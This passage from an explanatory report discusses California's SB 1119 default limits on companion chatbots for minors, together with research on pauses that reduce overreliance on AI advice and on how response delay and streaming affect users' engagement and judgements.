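For users known to be minors, California's 2025 companion chatbot law, SB 243, relied mainly on the three-hour reminders described earlier. A second law, SB 1119, replaces those rules with much stricter ones.

The governor signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. According to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, it is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after receiving tips from ChatGPT, and OpenAI supported it. The text of the law, published by CalMatters (2026), requires companion chatbots that admit children to start with four settings from 1 July 2027:

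- no memory of earlier conversations
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session
- at most two hours a day in total

Only a parent whose account is linked to the child's can change these settings. Most parental controls do nothing until a parent finds them and switches them on, but these are at their strictest by default, so they apply even to children whose parents have never heard of them.

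With a one-hour limit, a child on the default settings would never reach the old three-hour reminder in one session. The new law still requires companies to remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI, but it doesn't fix an interval. It also goes further than New York's law in limiting how chatbots encourage people to stay, by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. A teaser such as "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" might count as discouraging a break.

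The two-hour daily limit still allows 14 hours a week, and it covers only chatbots under one company's control, so a child who reaches it can move to another company's app. The time-limit provision also makes no exception for a child in the middle of a conversation about self-harm. Elsewhere, the law requires a referral to a crisis service and, for a credible and imminent threat, either a message to a linked parent or a direct connection to a helpline.

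The law may also affect adults, because a company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the child protections to everyone. A company can change the four settings only for people it knows are not children, so an adult who wants a companion to remember last week's conversation might have to prove their age first.

Nearly every control described so far has the weakness that people may never find it. The law addresses this by requiring companies to test, by January 2028 and every two years after that, whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. It also bans dark patterns in the design of these controls, so a company may not hide the time limit deep in its menus. The required tests won't show whether the limits help children. Nobody has compared children who have a one-hour limit with children who don't, and a limit could help one child sleep while interrupting another's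 homework.

### Making people think first

A time limit interrupts a conversation after an hour, whatever the user is doing. A designer can also add a pause at the point where the user makes a decision. Psychologists call such pauses cognitive forcing functions. They interrupt users' quick, automatic judgements and make them think, as a checklist does for a surgeon.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them with 199 Americans. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI, which was right about 75% of the time, suggested what to swap and gave supporting figures. The AI was not a chatbot, but participants still had to decide whether to follow its suggestions, as chatbot users do.

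Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage when it was low. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: make their own choice, which they could then revise; wait 30 seconds while the screen showed a message that the AI was processing the image; or click a button to request it. Another group had no AI.

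| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Suggestion with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Got both choices right, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The pauses reduced overreliance on the first choice by 16 percentage points, a larger drop than most warnings have produced. The three versions (deciding first, waiting and asking for advice) did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show which works best. On questions the AI got wrong, people who had a pause still did far worse than people who had no AI.

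Overall accuracy did not improve. Buçinca and colleagues don't report results for the questions the AI got right, but these can be estimated from the table. People who didn't have to pause found the right ingredient 56% of the time overall and 8% of the time on the quarter of questions the AI got wrong, so they must have found it about 72% of the time when the AI was right. The same calculation gives about 67% for people who had to pause. The pauses therefore seem to have helped when the AI was wrong and done some harm when it was right, because people relied on it too little.

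Taking these figures at face value, if the AI is right with probability p:

change in accuracy = 19 × (1 − p) − 5 × p

A pause helps overall only if the AI is right less than about 79% of the time. The five-point loss is a rough estimate, so the threshold is rough too. But it suggests that pausing before every answer would be a bad idea for a chatbot that is nearly always right, and a good idea on subjects where the chatbot is often wrong.

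A pause can also reduce overreliance without making people examine the advice more closely. For example, someone who has already chosen an answer may stick to it out of pride. Blanchard and colleagues list this experiment among the few that examine scepticism, but it recorded whether people disagreed with the AI, which they can do without noticing an error.

### Who benefits from a pause, and who dislikes it

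Buçinca and colleagues describe a trade-off in which people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, but their evidence is mixed. On average, people found the designs with a pause more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). Trust was only slightly lower (3.72, compared with 3.91), as was the wish to use the system (3.62, compared with 3.78), and neither difference was significant. The evidence for the trade-off is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, but this might be because trusting people follow more advice whatever the design.

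Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether the pauses helped everyone equally. They divided participants by their need for cognition, a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who enjoy it, the share who got both choices right when the AI was wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. They conclude that pauses could widen the gap between the two groups.

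That conclusion depends on which choice people were making. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking found the right ingredient 29% of the time with a pause and 8% without one. For the others, a pause raised the rate from 9% to 26%, nearly the same improvement. The benefit was less even for the harder task of choosing a replacement. People who enjoy effortful thinking also liked and trusted the designs with pauses less than those without, while the others rated both about the same. A company that removed pauses because of complaints might therefore be responding mostly to users who had benefited from them.

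Pauses have a different weakness when people write with an AI. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to do eight tasks each, writing customer-support answers based on company documents. A language model suggested text that sometimes contained invented information. The researchers tried three designs, "formulate", "read first" and "highlighting", meant to make people think about the model's text before using it.

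The designs that made people think first improved the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the harm from invented information. People often wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two contradicted each other. People writing an email or a report can keep both answers, which a multiple-choice experiment doesn't allow, so making them think first protects only part of what they write.

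People in the "formulate" group used more of the AI's text on tasks without the pause. Ashktorab and colleagues think they were making up for the effort they had spent earlier. If that is right, a pause may partly shift reliance from one task to the next, and measuring only the paused tasks would overstate its benefit. The study had only 34 participants, so this effect is tentative and would need to be tested in larger studies.

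These results fit those of Bo and colleagues. In their experiment, leaving out the final answer made people work it out for themselves and reduced their reliance on bad advice, but it may have reduced their reliance on good advice too.

### What slower answers do

Every chatbot makes people wait while it writes, and models that reason at length before answering make them wait longer. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models, compare the answers and can vote for one, to measure the effect of these waits. The study relied on busy days, when congestion at a model's provider slowed its answers whatever people had asked. Simply comparing fast and slow answers would have been misleading, because slow answers are often long answers to hard questions.

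In 324,029 conversations, doubling the wait lowered the chance that a visitor asked a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23%. Nearly all of the drop came from long waits. Visitors who typically waited 40 seconds were about as likely to continue as those who waited 10. In the slowest tenth of conversations, where the typical wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue.

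Slower replies were also followed by fewer further messages in 4.4 million replies from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations. That result is less consistent, because the estimate based on congestion was not distinguishable from zero for the GPT-4-class models.

Whether this is good or bad depends on which question goes unasked. The woman might give up before asking about warning signs, or she might put down her phone and go to bed. Chen and colleagues point out that people also stop because they have their answer. In real conversations, people often check an answer by asking the chatbot about it, so a wait that discourages follow-ups probably discourages some checking. During the 30-second wait in the carbohydrate experiment, people had a photograph to study, but a chatbot user can switch to another app.

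Answers that took longer to write also won no more votes, and the data rule out a gain of more than about 1.4 points when the wait doubled. But in a laboratory study by Tan and colleagues that the paper cites, people rated a chatbot's answers as more thoughtful when the first word took nine seconds to appear instead of two. Adding a delay for that reason would trick people, because it wouldn't improve the answer.

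The way an answer appeared on screen changed how people judged it. Chatbots normally stream an answer, showing it word by word as the model writes it. To save money, compar:IA sometimes reused a stored answer to a repeated question, such as what the capital of France is, and that answer appeared almost instantly. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. Voters were also seven percentage points more likely to call the text incorrect when it appeared at once.

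Votes don't measure reliance, but Chen and colleagues cite an experiment by Jin and Gong (2026) in which people accepted AI responses more readily when the text appeared word by word than when it appeared line by line. A 28-point gap between identical texts is also a reason for caution when judging chatbots by what users say about their answers. Streaming lets users stop an answer partway through, which they couldn't do if it appeared all at once, but it also seems to make the answer look better.

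### Defaults or choice?

The main objection to relying on controls is that users have to do the work. To benefit from editing, the woman with the headache has to notice her mistaken premise, know that editing differs from correcting, and find the right icon. The people who most need a limit on their time may also be the least likely to set one. People can also leave a control unused when it is in plain view, as many did with the search button in Yazan and colleagues' experiment.

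Defaults therefore largely determine which settings people end up with. If only one user in ten changes a setting, a break reminder that is off by default reaches at most 10% of users, while one that is on by default reaches at least 90%. The company has to choose one, so a default is never neutral. Turning on memory and notifications by default also steers people, usually towards using the product more.

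JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, makes much of the same objection. It lists designs associated with emotional harm, including features that prolong conversations and weak ways of disengaging. It also argues that companies' voluntary commitments have largely failed to prevent harm, citing the history of social media. But it says there is little evidence that particular features cause harm across the population. It recommends combining defaults that protect privacy with options that suit different users.

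The reason to let people choose their own settings is that the right ones vary from person to person. A chatbot that forgets each conversation protects privacy, but someone with a chronic illness would have to describe the illness again every time, and Bean and colleagues' medical experiment shows how easily people leave out important details. A one-hour limit that helps a lonely 13-year-old could stop a novelist mid-chapter. For adults, a protective default that they can change in a few seconds keeps most of the benefit and barely inconveniences the novelist.

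Controls are harder to get right for children. California law lets parents adjust each setting, which accommodates differences between families but doesn't help when a teenager and their parents disagree. A 17-year-old whose parents won't link an account can't turn memory on, however good the reason. The law makes one exception from age 16, allowing a product to keep old conversations for the user to continue, provided it doesn't use them to build a lasting profile.

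Both defaults and users' choices can vary from answer to answer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest showing a pause only when it is likely to improve the decision, based on how uncertain the AI is and how much the person enjoys effortful thinking. A chatbot could answer a question about a film immediately but ask the woman what she plans to do before advising her on her headache. This would spare people most of the interruptions, and it fits the estimate that pauses help only where the AI is often wrong. But it would also depend on how well the model's uncertainty predicts its errors. Because that prediction is imperfect, some confident mistakes would still reach the user without a pause.
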